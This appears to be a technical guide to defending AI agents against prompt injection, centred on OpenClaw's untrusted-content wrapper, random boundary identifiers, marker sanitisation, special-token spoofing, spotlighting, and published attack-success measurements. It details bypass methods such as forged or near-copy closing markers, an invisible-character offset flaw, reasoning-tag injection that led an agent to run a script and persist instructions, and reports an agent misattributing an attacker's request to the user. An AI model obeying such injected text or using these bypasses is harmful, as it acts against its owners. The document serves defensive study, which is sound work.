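OpenClaw's wrapper is useful to copy, partly because its developers have publicly fixed it several times. OpenSkyNet's copy of the module contains the whole wrapper, although current versions of OpenClaw differ from it in places.

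### One message before and after

Suppose a colleague sends this email to an address that the agent reads:

```
The printer works again, and Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock.
```

After wrapping, the model receives this:

```
[security notice, ten lines]

<<<EXTERNAL_UNTRUSTED_CONTENT id="3f9c1a7be2048d56">>>
Source: Email
From: maria@example.com
Subject: Thursday
---
The printer works again, and Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock.
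<<<END_EXTERNAL_UNTRUSTED_CONTENT id="3f9c1a7be2048d56">>>
```

The program builds the block in four steps:

1. Search the message for imitations of the two markers and replace each one with a placeholder.
2. Write a source label, followed by the sender and subject if there are any.
3. Generate a random identifier.
4. Join the parts in order: the notice, the opening marker, the label lines, three hyphens, the cleaned message and the closing marker.

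The search has to come before the last step, or the program would also replace its own markers.

The closing marker matters more than the opening one because it shows where the email ends and text from the developer or user resumes. Without it, an attacker could end an email with a sentence that the model might mistake for the user's next request.

The source label lets the model distinguish an email from a web page and helps a person reading the log see where a text came in. The module has eight labels: email, webhook, API, browser, channel metadata, web search, web fetch, and "External" for everything else.

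The security notice is about 85 words long, roughly seven times the length of the colleague's message. It tells the model not to treat the content as system instructions, and not to run tools mentioned in it unless the user's actual request makes that appropriate. It then tells the model to ignore any instructions to delete data, run system commands, change its behaviour, reveal sensitive information, or message third parties.

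The agent can apply the exception for the user's actual request, which a detector can't do because it reads only the message, but the list of five has no such exception. If the owner asks the agent to deal with an email, and the email asks it to send the minutes to a client, one line of the notice allows the agent to write to the client and another forbids it. A developer whose agent has a narrower job can write a shorter notice that avoids this contradiction.

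The notice's position also affects how much authority it has. When the agent fetches a web page, the notice arrives in the same tool result as the page, so its role gives it no more authority than the attacker's words. Hines and colleagues instead put their explanation in the system prompt, which models learn to rank above tool results. The module omits the notice for web search results and keeps only the markers. OpenClaw does the same for files that arrive through one of its programming interfaces. Omitting the notice saves space when a search returns many results, but the model must then infer the markers' meaning from their names or from an explanation elsewhere in the prompt.

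### The random identifier

The identifier consists of eight random bytes, which the program writes as 16 hexadecimal digits. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ possible identifiers, or about 18 quintillion. The attacker has to write the email before the program generates the identifier, so they can only guess the closing marker. A million emails, each with a different guess, would give the attacker about one chance in 18 trillion of a match.

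Hines and colleagues use the same reasoning for their marks. They assume that an attacker has read the entire system prompt, so a fixed mark would not be secret. If the program draws *k* characters at random from a set of *N*, there are *N*ᵏ possible marks. OpenClaw draws 16 digits from a set of 16, which gives 16¹⁶ possible marks, again equal to 2⁶⁴.

Earlier versions of OpenClaw had no identifier. In version 2026.2.9, which Mint Security audited, the closing marker was the same every time, and anyone could copy it from the public source code.

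The program has to generate a new identifier for every text. If it used one for a whole session, the agent might reveal it by repeating a marker in a reply. Agents do seem to repeat markers in practice, since OpenClaw's *Gateway/Chat UI* change removes leftover wrapper text from final chat replies. With a new identifier each time, an attacker gains little from seeing an old one.

However, 2⁶⁴ measures only how hard the identifier is to guess. Once the text is in the prompt, no program checks that the opening and closing markers have the same identifier. A parser would ignore a closing marker with the wrong identifier, but a language model may treat that marker, or one with no identifier, as the end of the untrusted text. The notice doesn't mention the identifiers. A developer could add that they must match, but would then have to test whether the model follows that instruction.

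### Replacing imitation markers

The wrapper has to remove near copies of the marker as well as exact ones, because a model may accept them too. OpenClaw's developers have repeatedly extended the search for such copies. In *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants*, urianpaul94 and frankekn extended it to markers with spaces or tabs in place of the underscores, explaining in a comment that models may still read these as trusted boundaries. A later change, *fix: harden external content marker sanitization*, dealt with invisible characters inside a marker.

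OpenSkyNet's copy includes both changes. According to its code, it handles the following variations:

| Imitation marker | Does the search find it? |
|---|---|
| Exact name, in capitals or lower case, with or without an identifier | Yes |
| Full-width letters or look-alike angle brackets | Yes |
| Spaces, tabs or line breaks for underscores | Yes |
| Invisible characters inside the name | Yes |
| Two angle brackets on each side where the real marker has three | No |
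| A slash or an extra word before the name | No |
| Hyphens for underscores | No |
| Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones | No |

Mint Security pointed out the two-bracket gap and described how an attacker could use it to surround an injection with false markers. The attacker writes a false closing marker, a false notice that the system has verified the next instructions, the injection, and a false opening marker. The real closing marker then appears to end a second, harmless block.

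A program can find an imitation marker and still remove the wrong characters. OpenSkyNet's code searches a copy of the message without invisible characters, but makes the replacement at the same positions in the original message. Each invisible character in the original pushes the text after it further along, so with enough of them before an imitation marker, the program cuts out other text and leaves the whole marker in place. OpenClaw's tests for the change put invisible characters only inside the marker, so they wouldn't catch this. The fix is to record each character's position in the original message, as a detector also has to do when it cuts out a matched phrase.

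The list of imitations can always grow. OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk of an escape from the wrapper as medium because people regularly discover new ways to escape.

IronClaw's documentation describes two simpler wrappers. The one for emails and webhooks has a similar notice, then a fixed line containing "BEGIN EXTERNAL CONTENT" and a matching "END" line. These lines have no identifier, so an attacker can copy the closing line exactly. A separate sanitiser removes known injection markers, but the documentation doesn't mention copies of the closing line among them. A developer who adopts this format should add an identifier and a search for forgeries.

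IronClaw's wrapper for tool output instead encloses the text in opening and closing `tool_output` tags and escapes three characters inside it: `<` becomes `&lt;`, `>` becomes `&gt;` and `&` becomes `&amp;`. The content therefore can't contain the closing tag, and the program needs neither a secret nor a list of imitations to guarantee this. However, escaping makes code and web pages harder to read, and an agent that edits code might copy the escapes into a file. Escaping also doesn't change look-alike brackets, and a model may still understand an escaped tag.

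### Text that turns into a control token

A boundary marker can't protect against a fault in the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. Each control token that separates messages has a reserved number and a written form that people use in documentation. Some tokenizers convert this written form into the reserved number wherever it occurs, including inside a stranger's message.

*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays an explanation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gives an example from Microsoft's small model Phi-3. By default, Phi-3's tokenizer converts the text of the token that opens the assistant's turn into a single token, number 32001. With the option `split_special_tokens`, it splits the same text into six ordinary tokens.

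If a server uses the default on an incoming message, a stranger can cause a real role change by typing the written form. The model then treats the untrusted message as finished and the text that follows as coming from the system or the user. The random identifier doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can start a new message inside the boundary marker without closing it.

OpenClaw's warning about self-hosted models names four serving programs: vLLM, SGLang, TGI and LM Studio. OpenAI and Anthropic already clean the requests that reach their own services. OpenClaw removes the written forms used by six groups of models, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, from both the content and its metadata. OpenSkyNet's copy of the wrapper doesn't remove them.

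Removing the written forms works only for those on the list, and it changes the message, which is inconvenient for someone asking the agent about chat templates. Splitting keeps the text intact and changes only the token numbers. It is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query available here. Because the tokenizer follows a fixed rule, nothing a stranger types can produce the reserved number of a token that the option covers while splitting is on. A developer can confirm this by running each written form through the tokenizer and checking the output.

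The option splits only tokens that a tokenizer configuration declares special, though, so its coverage needs checking. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option does not split the tokens that enclose tool output, where an agent reads most web pages and files.

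The researchers also measured how much an attack depends on the reserved number. They gave models the same forged template twice, once with reserved numbers and once with the same characters split into ordinary tokens, and controlled for the extra tokens. Splitting lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four families of open-weight models. For Qwen3-8B, from the fourth family, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged turn from its text while reasoning. With its reasoning suppressed, the drop grew to 50 points.

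Large commercial models can make the same mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put imitation role markers into tool output, along with text written like a user's request. The tokenizers correctly treated the imitations as ordinary text. In a simple test with everyday tasks such as forwarding an email, the attack still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5 per cent).

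In AgentDojo's simulated office, they also counted how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the user asked for it directly:

| Model | User asks | Forged user message in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

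For four of the six models, a forged request was about as effective as a real one. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters, with no filter or escaping, so an agent that removes imitation role markers should do better. Splitting determines which token numbers the model receives, which a developer can check, but not how the model interprets an imitation made of ordinary tokens. OpenClaw's boundary marker is also made of ordinary tokens, so it too depends on the model's interpretation and can only change how often injections succeed. A different kind of defence is to train the model to respect reserved tokens.

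### Three forms of spotlighting

OpenClaw's wrapper is an example of spotlighting, a family of techniques that Hines and colleagues introduced to help a model distinguish untrusted text from the rest of the prompt. In all three forms they describe, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

| Form | The sentence "The printer works again." | Characters |
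|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The printer works again.>>` | 28 |
| Datamarking | `The^printer^works^again.` | 24 |
| Encoding (Base64) | `VGhlIHByaW50ZXIgd29ya3MgYWdhaW4u` | 32 |

Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text and leaves everything between them unchanged, so people and models can read the content as before. The added length is the same for any message. OpenClaw's two markers take up 112 characters, not counting the notice and labels. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who knows the markers can include them in the message. Adding a random identifier to the markers guards only against exact copies.

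Datamarking repeats a mark throughout the text. The simplest version replaces every space with a character such as a caret. If an attacker forges a closing marker, the words after it still have carets between them, which is evidence that they are untrusted. A one-character mark keeps the text the same length, although the unusual text may use more tokens. Longer random marks are harder to imitate but lengthen the text. A five-character mark, for example, lengthens the sentence about the printer from 24 characters to 36.

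An attacker can avoid simple datamarking by writing without spaces, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting marks at random positions between tokens. They also suggest using a Unicode private-use character as the mark, which ordinary text shouldn't contain and which the program can delete from incoming messages first. People can read datamarked prose with some effort. Datamarking is less suitable for code, where spaces often affect the meaning. Marks at random positions can also break up a link or an address that the agent has to copy.

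Encoding rewrites the whole text in another notation, so that every part of it looks different from the instructions. Base64 makes the text about a third longer and unreadable to a person without a decoder. The developer has to choose the notation carefully. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can therefore send a message already in ROT13, and the defence itself will turn it into plain English. Base64 avoids this attack in practice, because its output has no spaces and few readable instructions decode to valid text.

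The model also has to decode the text correctly. In tests on four standard language tasks, datamarking did not make GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers worse, but Base64 made them much worse. GPT-4 could do most of the tasks with encoded text. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones probably decode more reliably, but an agent can still fail its task by misreading one digit of an invoice number. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, after testing on the developer's own tasks.

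The detector should run before datamarking or encoding, because OpenClaw's override patterns require spaces between words and would not match datamarked or encoded text.

### Faults in construction and how they show

The most common fault in these accounts is a path that bypasses the wrapper. Mint Security found that OpenClaw 2026.2.9 wrapped a web page when the agent opened it with the built-in fetching tool, but not when it downloaded the same page with `curl`, a command-line program. Which method the agent used depended on the skill. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, used `curl` for everything, so posts by strangers arrived with no marker. Incoming text for scheduled jobs also went unwrapped, because OpenClaw wrapped a job's text only if its session key began with `hook:`, and a scheduled job's key began with `cron:`.

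Other inputs had to be wrapped separately. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* added wrapping for the browser's page snapshots, tab lists and console messages, and the contacts and locations used in Imperva's attacks stayed outside the markers until version 2026.4.23. None of the module's eight labels refers to an ordinary chat message, and Mint Security searched the code and found no call that wrapped one. However, OpenClaw's current documentation lists incoming channel content among the texts it cleans. Because the wrapper also removes control tokens, text that bypasses it gets neither the markers nor the token removal.

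A developer can find this fault by tracing a test word to the model provider, but only if they do it for each tool as well as each channel. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) recommend sending all traffic to the model through a single point in the program. OpenClaw had no such point when they examined it for the security company HiddenLayer. A single point could let a developer wrap everything by default and list the exceptions.

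Metadata can end up outside the markers even when the message is inside. OpenSkyNet's module writes a job's name and number above the notice. That is harmless if the owner chose the name, but not if the program took it from an incoming request. The sender and subject are inside the markers, but the module doesn't search them for imitation markers, so a subject line can contain a false closing marker.

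Some of OpenClaw's faults of this kind ranked outside text above the owner's. Slack channel topics entered the system prompt until version 2026.2.3, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) reports that the program presented text from webhook wake requests as a trusted system event, and GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes the same treatment of output from background programs. Line breaks in a folder name could also disrupt the prompt, as OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* explains, and OpenClaw now removes such characters from the path. A developer can find these faults by entering a line break followed by a test word in a field. If the word appears above the opening marker, or on its own line that looks like part of the program's text, the field is in the wrong place.

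McCauley and colleagues found a further weakness in the system prompt. OpenClaw's prompt defined its own control sequences, including tags for the list of skills, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. These tags were plain text, unlike the chat template's control tokens, and anyone could read them in the public code. The wrapper searched for imitations of its own two markers but ignored all other tags. An attacker could therefore write a passage inside the reasoning tags, and the model might continue as if it had already reasoned about the request and decided to comply.

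HiddenLayer demonstrated this with a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent downloaded and ran the attackers' script without asking for approval. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in every new session's prompt and that the agent checks every 30 minutes. The agent then regularly visited the attackers' server for new tasks. In a second demonstration, near copies of the boundary markers, with a slash or the word "BEGIN" added, got the agent to ignore the user's request and run code. HiddenLayer sells defences against such attacks, and its account gives no success rates. The markers in the version it tested also had no random identifiers. The later search in OpenSkyNet's copy would still miss both altered markers.

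A developer can look for the same weakness by listing every tag that the system prompt defines, putting each one in a harmless message, and checking whether the tag reaches the model unchanged. The wrapper can then replace any that do, too. If the program controls the format, it can give its tags new random names in each session, for the same reason it gives every marker a new identifier.

Finally, somebody may have switched the wrapper off. OpenClaw's `allowUnsafeExternalContent` setting does this for webhooks, Gmail and scheduled jobs. It is off by default, and the documentation advises turning it on only briefly, for debugging. If a developer forgets to turn it off, messages from that source lose their markers and notice, and a test on another source won't reveal the problem. The developer should therefore search the configuration for the setting and run an automated check on each source.

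## How much boundary markers reduce obedience in controlled tests

A boundary marker protects an agent only to the extent that the model treats it as a boundary, so its effect has to be measured. Published results range from no visible effect to complete protection, and much of the variation comes from differences in test setup.

### Building a fair comparison

To test whether a wrapper helps an agent that reads Slack, a developer could plant a request in each of 100 posts and run the agent on every post twice, once with the wrapper and once without. Everything else would stay the same, including the model and its settings, the user's request, the tools and the wording of the planted requests.

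The developer can't take the undefended agent's attack success rate from someone else's paper. Debenedetti and colleagues give two rates for the same attack on an undefended GPT-4o, 47.7 per cent in one table and 57.7 per cent in another. Using the wrong one would shift the marker's measured effect by ten percentage points.

The choice of attack makes a larger difference. In the same tests, a planted line labelled as a to-do item succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time. A message that claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to start with the attacker's task succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time. A marker can't do much to lower a success rate that is already close to zero, so testing one against the to-do line would show little about how well the marker works.

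Most wrappers combine a marker with a warning, such as a rule never to obey instructions between the marks. Finding out which of them has the effect takes four conditions:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | Undefended agent | Warning alone |
| Marker | Marker alone | Marker and warning |

Combining boundary markers with a rule about the text between them may reduce obedience by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the rule is useless without the markers.

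An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the developer also has to check that the agent still does its job, both on ordinary posts and when the user has asked it to do what a post says.

Finally, the test needs enough trials. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

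At a success rate of 50 per cent, 40 trials give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, 100 give 10 and 1,000 give 3. The approximation behind these margins becomes inaccurate near 0 and 100 per cent, where statisticians use corrected versions such as the Wilson interval. Neither formula accounts for similarity between attacks, so testing a thousand variations on one trick gives a precise success rate for that trick but little information about others.

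### Early tests, on models that are now obsolete

In 2023, an online course presented in partnership with OpenAI recommended delimiters as a way to avoid prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, tried the course's example, which asked ChatGPT to summarise a text enclosed in backticks. The instruction planted in the text failed, as the course had predicted. When he instead wrote a text with a sentence about owls, a line that looked like the finished summary, and a new request for a poem, the model wrote the poem.

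This attack contained no delimiters, so stripping out forged delimiters or randomizing the real ones wouldn't have stopped it. It succeeded once, with no warning in the prompt. That refutes the claim that delimiters prevent injection, but it doesn't establish a success rate.

In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) measured obedience rates using BIPIA, the benchmark Liu and Biswas used to test detectors. It has 86,250 test prompts and also covers web pages and news articles. They tried two ways of showing a model where outside text ends, each with a reminder not to follow instructions in that text. One put the outside text in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in the latest turn. The other gave the model worked examples in which an assistant answered without following instructions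 in the outside text.

| Model | No defence | Worked examples | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.0% | 24.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.2% | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.3% | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% |

Moving the text to an earlier turn cut the attack success rate by between 30 and 50 per cent, while the worked examples made Vicuna-13B slightly worse. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. Moving the text reduced GPT-4's rate from 39.2 to 18.1 per cent when it was summarising news, but only from 27.9 to 25.9 per cent when it was answering questions about web pages. Answers to clean prompts were little affected and contained about as many of the expected words as before.

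Neither method encloses the text in a marker. The paper's conclusion mentions "border strings" among its techniques, but its main results cover only these two methods, so those results are weak evidence about markers like OpenClaw's. Yi and colleagues did test markers by adding two new tokens to the Vicuna models to enclose outside text and training the models to ignore instructions between them. Both models' rates fell to about 0.5 per cent, although Vicuna-13B's score on a general test of helpfulness dropped from 5.21 to 4.55.

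Hines and colleagues compared the three forms of spotlighting on their 1,000 documents with a planted keyword instruction, without retraining the models. Where the table gives a single figure, it is the attack success rate with the defence in place.

| Form, with a warning | Model | Summarising | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 60% → about 30% | – |
| Datamarking | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 50% → 3.1% | 8.0% |
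| Datamarking | text-davinci-003 | About 40% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Datamarking | GPT-4 | – | 1.0% |
| Encoding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 1.8% |

A warning with no marks barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate. It helped the older text-davinci-003 more, but many attacks still worked.

The zero attack success rate for encoding is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-3.5 Turbo handles Base64 badly and probably failed to read some of the planted instructions. Datamarking is more convincing because it didn't make the model's answers worse. With 1,000 documents, the 95 per cent interval around its 3.1 per cent attack success rate is only about 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. But every attack was a variation on the same keyword request, so the interval doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, such as a polite request for an invoice.

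Debenedetti and colleagues tested delimiting on a GPT-4o agent by putting symbols around everything its tools returned and telling the model never to obey instructions between those symbols. Over 629 test cases, the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack rose from 50.0 to 55.6 per cent (each ±3.9 points). The intervals overlap, so the gain may be due to chance, but there is no sign that delimiting made the agent worse at its tasks. The researchers suggest that several of their defences improved performance on ordinary tasks by putting more emphasis on the user's original instructions.

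The Slack workspace was the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 92 per cent against the undefended agent. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to the large share of the tool output that attackers controlled there. A result averaged over email, travel and banking tasks may therefore understate the risk to a messaging agent.

All of these models are obsolete. Text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna and the 2023 version of GPT-4 date from the first years of chat models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times. The rates measured on them are useful as history and for comparing conditions, but a developer shouldn't expect the same percentages from a current model.

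### Separating the marker from the warning

Akdemir and Levy tested a boundary marker with no warning in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*. They work for the job site Indeed, where some applicants use tiny white text to hide instructions to an AI in their CVs. In 2025 they inserted ten injections into CVs and had five OpenAI models rate how well each applicant met the employer's criteria. The models were three sizes of GPT-4.1 and two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

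They tested each combination of a model and an injection on 50 pairs of an applicant and a job, with 485 criteria in total. They counted the attack as successful if it significantly reduced the number of criteria for which the model found no evidence in the CV. Each figure below is the number of the 50 model-injection combinations in which the attack succeeded, with the CV supplied as tool output.

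| Defence | Ratings only | Model also reports injections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 17 |
| `<UNTRUSTED>` tags alone | 24 | 15 |
| Tags, with a warning about tool output | 20 | 12 |
| Tags, with a warning that mentions them | 15 | 7 |
| Tags, with a claim that this CV contains an attack | 11 | 6 |
| The same, with the claim right before and after the CV | 6 | 6 |

The tags alone reduced successful injections from 27 to 24, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding a warning that explained the tags prevented another 9. Requiring the model to state in its output whether the CV contained an injection prevented 10 without any tags, but it did not help when the CV was in the system message.

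Claiming that there was an attack worked best, even though the claim would be false for most CVs. On clean CVs, it caused problems only for o4-mini, which sometimes refused to give ratings. Akdemir and Levy looked mainly at how often the models found no evidence and left the effect on overall rating quality to future work.

They never tested a warning without tags, so their results can't show how much the tags added to the warning's effect. Hines and colleagues tested a warning alone but not a marker alone. Yi and colleagues came closest to a complete set of comparisons on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using separate turns or worked examples in place of a marker. Removing either the boundary or the reminder raised the attack success rate, and removing the boundary raised it more.

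Together, these results suggest that a marker and a warning each work poorly without the other. A tag's meaning is unclear without an explanation, and a rule about "the document" is vague if nothing marks where the document ends. This is still an inference from different models and tasks, and none of these studies ran all four conditions with an ordinary text marker on a current agent.

### Different models, different results

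The broadest comparison across models is informal. Whetlan's *I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs* describes about 5,500 runs in which a model had to summarise a document of around 1,000 words. The document contained an instruction to output a particular string, and an attack succeeded if the string appeared in the summary. In the defended runs, random markers of 128 hexadecimal characters enclosed the document, and the prompt included a rule to treat the enclosed text as data.

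With boundary markers, the average injection success rate fell from 39.3 to 10.3 per cent. Grok 3-mini-fast fell from 68 per cent to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro also fell from high rates to zero. Two older Claude models followed no injections with or without the markers. Qwen Turbo still followed 41 per cent of injections with the markers in place.

The wording of the rule mattered too. Across all models, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time with a terse rule and 10.9 per cent with one that explained the threat. For Kimi, the figures were 2.2 and 50 per cent. In Akdemir and Levy's tests, by contrast, the most alarming wording worked best. Developers should therefore try several wordings on the model they will use.

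Whetlan's results are worth following up but too limited to rely on. The test covers one task, only in English and without tools, and doesn't check whether the summaries were still good. The marker also always came with a rule. The averages don't quite match, because the midpoint between 3.7 and 10.9 is 7.3 but the overall rate with markers is 10.3. Other wordings or uneven numbers of runs probably account for the difference.

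*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes cryptographic boundaries between parts of a prompt and tests them on a small set of attacks. The attacks imitated the end of a review, then added a false system note asking for the top rating. Without the fences, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 47 of 50 attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed about 40. With the fences and instructions about them, neither model followed any.

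The test ran each condition three times, for a total of 150 attempts per model. But Claude's count without fences was 47 in every run, which suggests that the repeats mostly reproduced the same outcomes. If the evidence is closer to 50 independent attempts, zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. *Prompt Fencing* describes the result as a proof of concept that needs larger datasets and other kinds of attack.

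### Fixed and random markers

A test can show whether random identifiers like OpenClaw's help only if it includes attackers who try to forge the marker. Random and fixed markers should work equally well against an attack like Willison's, which ignores the delimiters.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) tested 16 attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, comparing markers drawn from a fixed pool with markers generated for each request. Against an attack that combined an urgent tone with digits in place of letters, the success rate fell from 88 per cent with the fixed pool to 38 per cent with per-request markers, and the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap.

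Secrecy doesn't obviously help against that attack, since an attacker can use urgency and altered spelling without knowing the marker. The new markers may have worked better with the model because of how they looked. The result is also one of 16, and a headline figure chosen from several usually overstates the typical effect. A different attack exposed a marker from the fixed pool in 46.7 per cent of runs but never exposed a new marker. That finding fits the purpose of random markers better, because an attacker can reuse a leaked marker only if the program also reuses it.

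Whetlan tested a forgery in which the planted text contained the actual random closing marker, which an ordinary attacker would not know. It succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time, close to the 10.3 per cent average for all attacks. Knowing the marker gave the attacker no clear advantage in that test, so keeping it secret would have prevented little.

One reason could be that models also respond to approximate copies of control tokens. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), which tests a way to stop outside text from turning into these tokens, reports that a misspelled imitation of one still succeeded 93 per cent of the time when the prompt contained only a task instruction.

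Whether an injection used real control tokens became important once the prompt included a defence. On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, plain-text injections succeeded against the defended prompt 4.1 and 0.0 per cent of the time, but a forged turn with real control tokens succeeded 98.3 and 99.0 per cent of the time. Preventing the text from producing those tokens lowered the rates to 50.0 and 23.3 per cent. Testing the defended prompt only with plain-text injections would therefore make it seem almost perfect.

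A marker's appearance may also matter. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared 84 markers (called "separators" in the paper). Long ones with repeated symbols and explicit words for the beginning and end did best. The researchers had discarded any initial candidate that let through more than 20 per cent of a set of strong attacks, then refined the rest with an algorithm that combines and varies the best ones. This selection favours markers that work against the chosen attacks, so different attacks could produce a different ranking.

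A random identifier is still preferable to a fixed marker because it takes almost no effort to add and prevents attackers from copying the marker exactly. However, the tests give little support for expecting randomness alone to greatly reduce the attack success rate.

### An agent that has learned to do what files ask

The tests so far used agents that do not change over time, but Wang and colleagues tested markers on OpenClaw agents that had learned from their users' approval. Their results are the most useful in this section for a personal agent because the tests used a current model and checked whether the agent still did what the user had authorised.

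In the learning phase, the user asked the agent to read a file and complete the task described in it, and praised the agent when it did so. The agents then changed in one of two ways:

- Reinforcement learning adjusted the model itself, in 64 updates based on 48 practice files.
- Skill learning left the model alone. After each of 12 conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote reusable instructions, and the agent's program inserted 17 of these skills into every later prompt.

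Both kinds of learning can teach an agent to obey files in general. Every model Wang and colleagues tested became easier to attack on average across five tasks. The largest change was in GPT-OSS-120B, where the average attack success rate rose from 4.7 to 53.5 per cent after skill learning.

The marker test used Qwen3.8-27B and 40 new files, each ending with a polite request to create another file in a hidden directory. The user asked only what the file said, so creating the second file counted as a successful attack. A small program between the agent and the model placed two fixed lines around every tool result. It also added a rule to the end of the system prompt that tool output was data and that the model should not carry out requests in it unless the user had explicitly asked. In the comparison condition, the same program passed everything on unchanged.

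| Agent | Attacks, no markers | Attacks, markers and rule | Authorised tasks done, no markers | Authorised tasks done, markers and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 97.5% | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38 of 40 (95.0%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 100% | 100% |
| Before skill learning | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| After skill learning | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 100% | 100% |

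The two unadapted agents use the same model with slightly different settings. Wang and colleagues ran them three times on the 40 files and the adapted agents once.

The reduction is too large to be due to chance. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals are about 24 to 53 per cent for 15 of 40 and about 33 to 63 per cent for 19 of 40, both far below the rates without markers. The two intervals overlap, so the test can't show whether the defence works better after one kind of learning than the other.

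No attack succeeded against the unadapted agents, with or without the defence, so a test on those agents alone would have made the defence seem pointless. A few weeks of approving feedback could then have made the agents vulnerable, and the defence only partly corrects this. A developer whose agent learns from its users therefore needs to repeat the test as the agent changes.

Markers undid less of the damage from skill learning than Wang and colleagues had expected. They had predicted that markers would undo nearly all of it, because the skills change only the prompt and leave the model's judgement intact. When the defence worked, the agent recognised that the request came from the file and asked the user whether to carry it out. When it failed, the agent often attributed the attacker's request to the user and reported that it had created the file "as requested".

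The drop from 95.0 to 37.5 per cent reflects the combined effect of the markers and the rule in the system prompt, because no condition tested either one alone. The rule states the distinction the agents had failed to make, between tasks the user has authorised and tasks that merely appear in a file. The usual spotlighting rule, never to obey anything between the marks, might have produced a lower attack rate, but Wang and colleagues rejected it because it would also have forbidden the task in a file that the user had asked the agent to complete.

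The test also covers only one harmless action in one kind of file, and the attacker did not try to forge the markers, which were the same every time. The two adapted agents were unusually vulnerable, starting near 95 per cent, whereas Qwen3.8-27B averaged only about 19 per cent over five tasks in the main experiment after either kind of learning. A high starting rate makes an improvement easier to see, but the same defence might remove a different share of attacks from an agent that starts at 19 per cent.

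Changing the feedback had a larger effect than adding markers. In a separate experiment on the same task, Qwen3.8-27B had a success rate of 35.0 per cent after skill learning when its practice included approval only for completed tasks and for reading files without requests. The rate was 5.8 per cent when the practice also included approval for leaving unrequested tasks alone.

### The results side by side

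Each row below shows how much obedience changed within one test. The absolute rates aren't comparable between rows because the attacks and tasks differ. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the rates don't apply to attackers who revise an attack after seeing it fail.

| Test | Model | Defence | ASR without | ASR with | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hines and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Delimiters and warning | About 60% | About 30% | – |
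| Hines and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Datamarking and warning | About 50% | 3.1% | No loss on four language tasks |
| Yi and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Earlier turn and reminder | 31.0% | 20.6% | No loss |
| Akdemir and Levy | Five OpenAI models | Tags alone | 27 of 50 | 24 of 50 | – |
| Akdemir and Levy | Five OpenAI models | Tags and a warning that mentions them | 27 of 50 | 15 of 50 | – |
| *Prompt Fencing* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fences and instructions | 94% | 0% | – |
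| Whetlan | 13 models | Random markers and rule | 39.3% | 10.3% | – |
| Dorzhiev and Liu | Llama-3.3-70B | New markers for each request, one attack | 88% (fixed pool) | 38% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, unadapted | Fixed markers and authorisation rule | 0% | 0% | Authorised tasks up 2.5 to 5 points |
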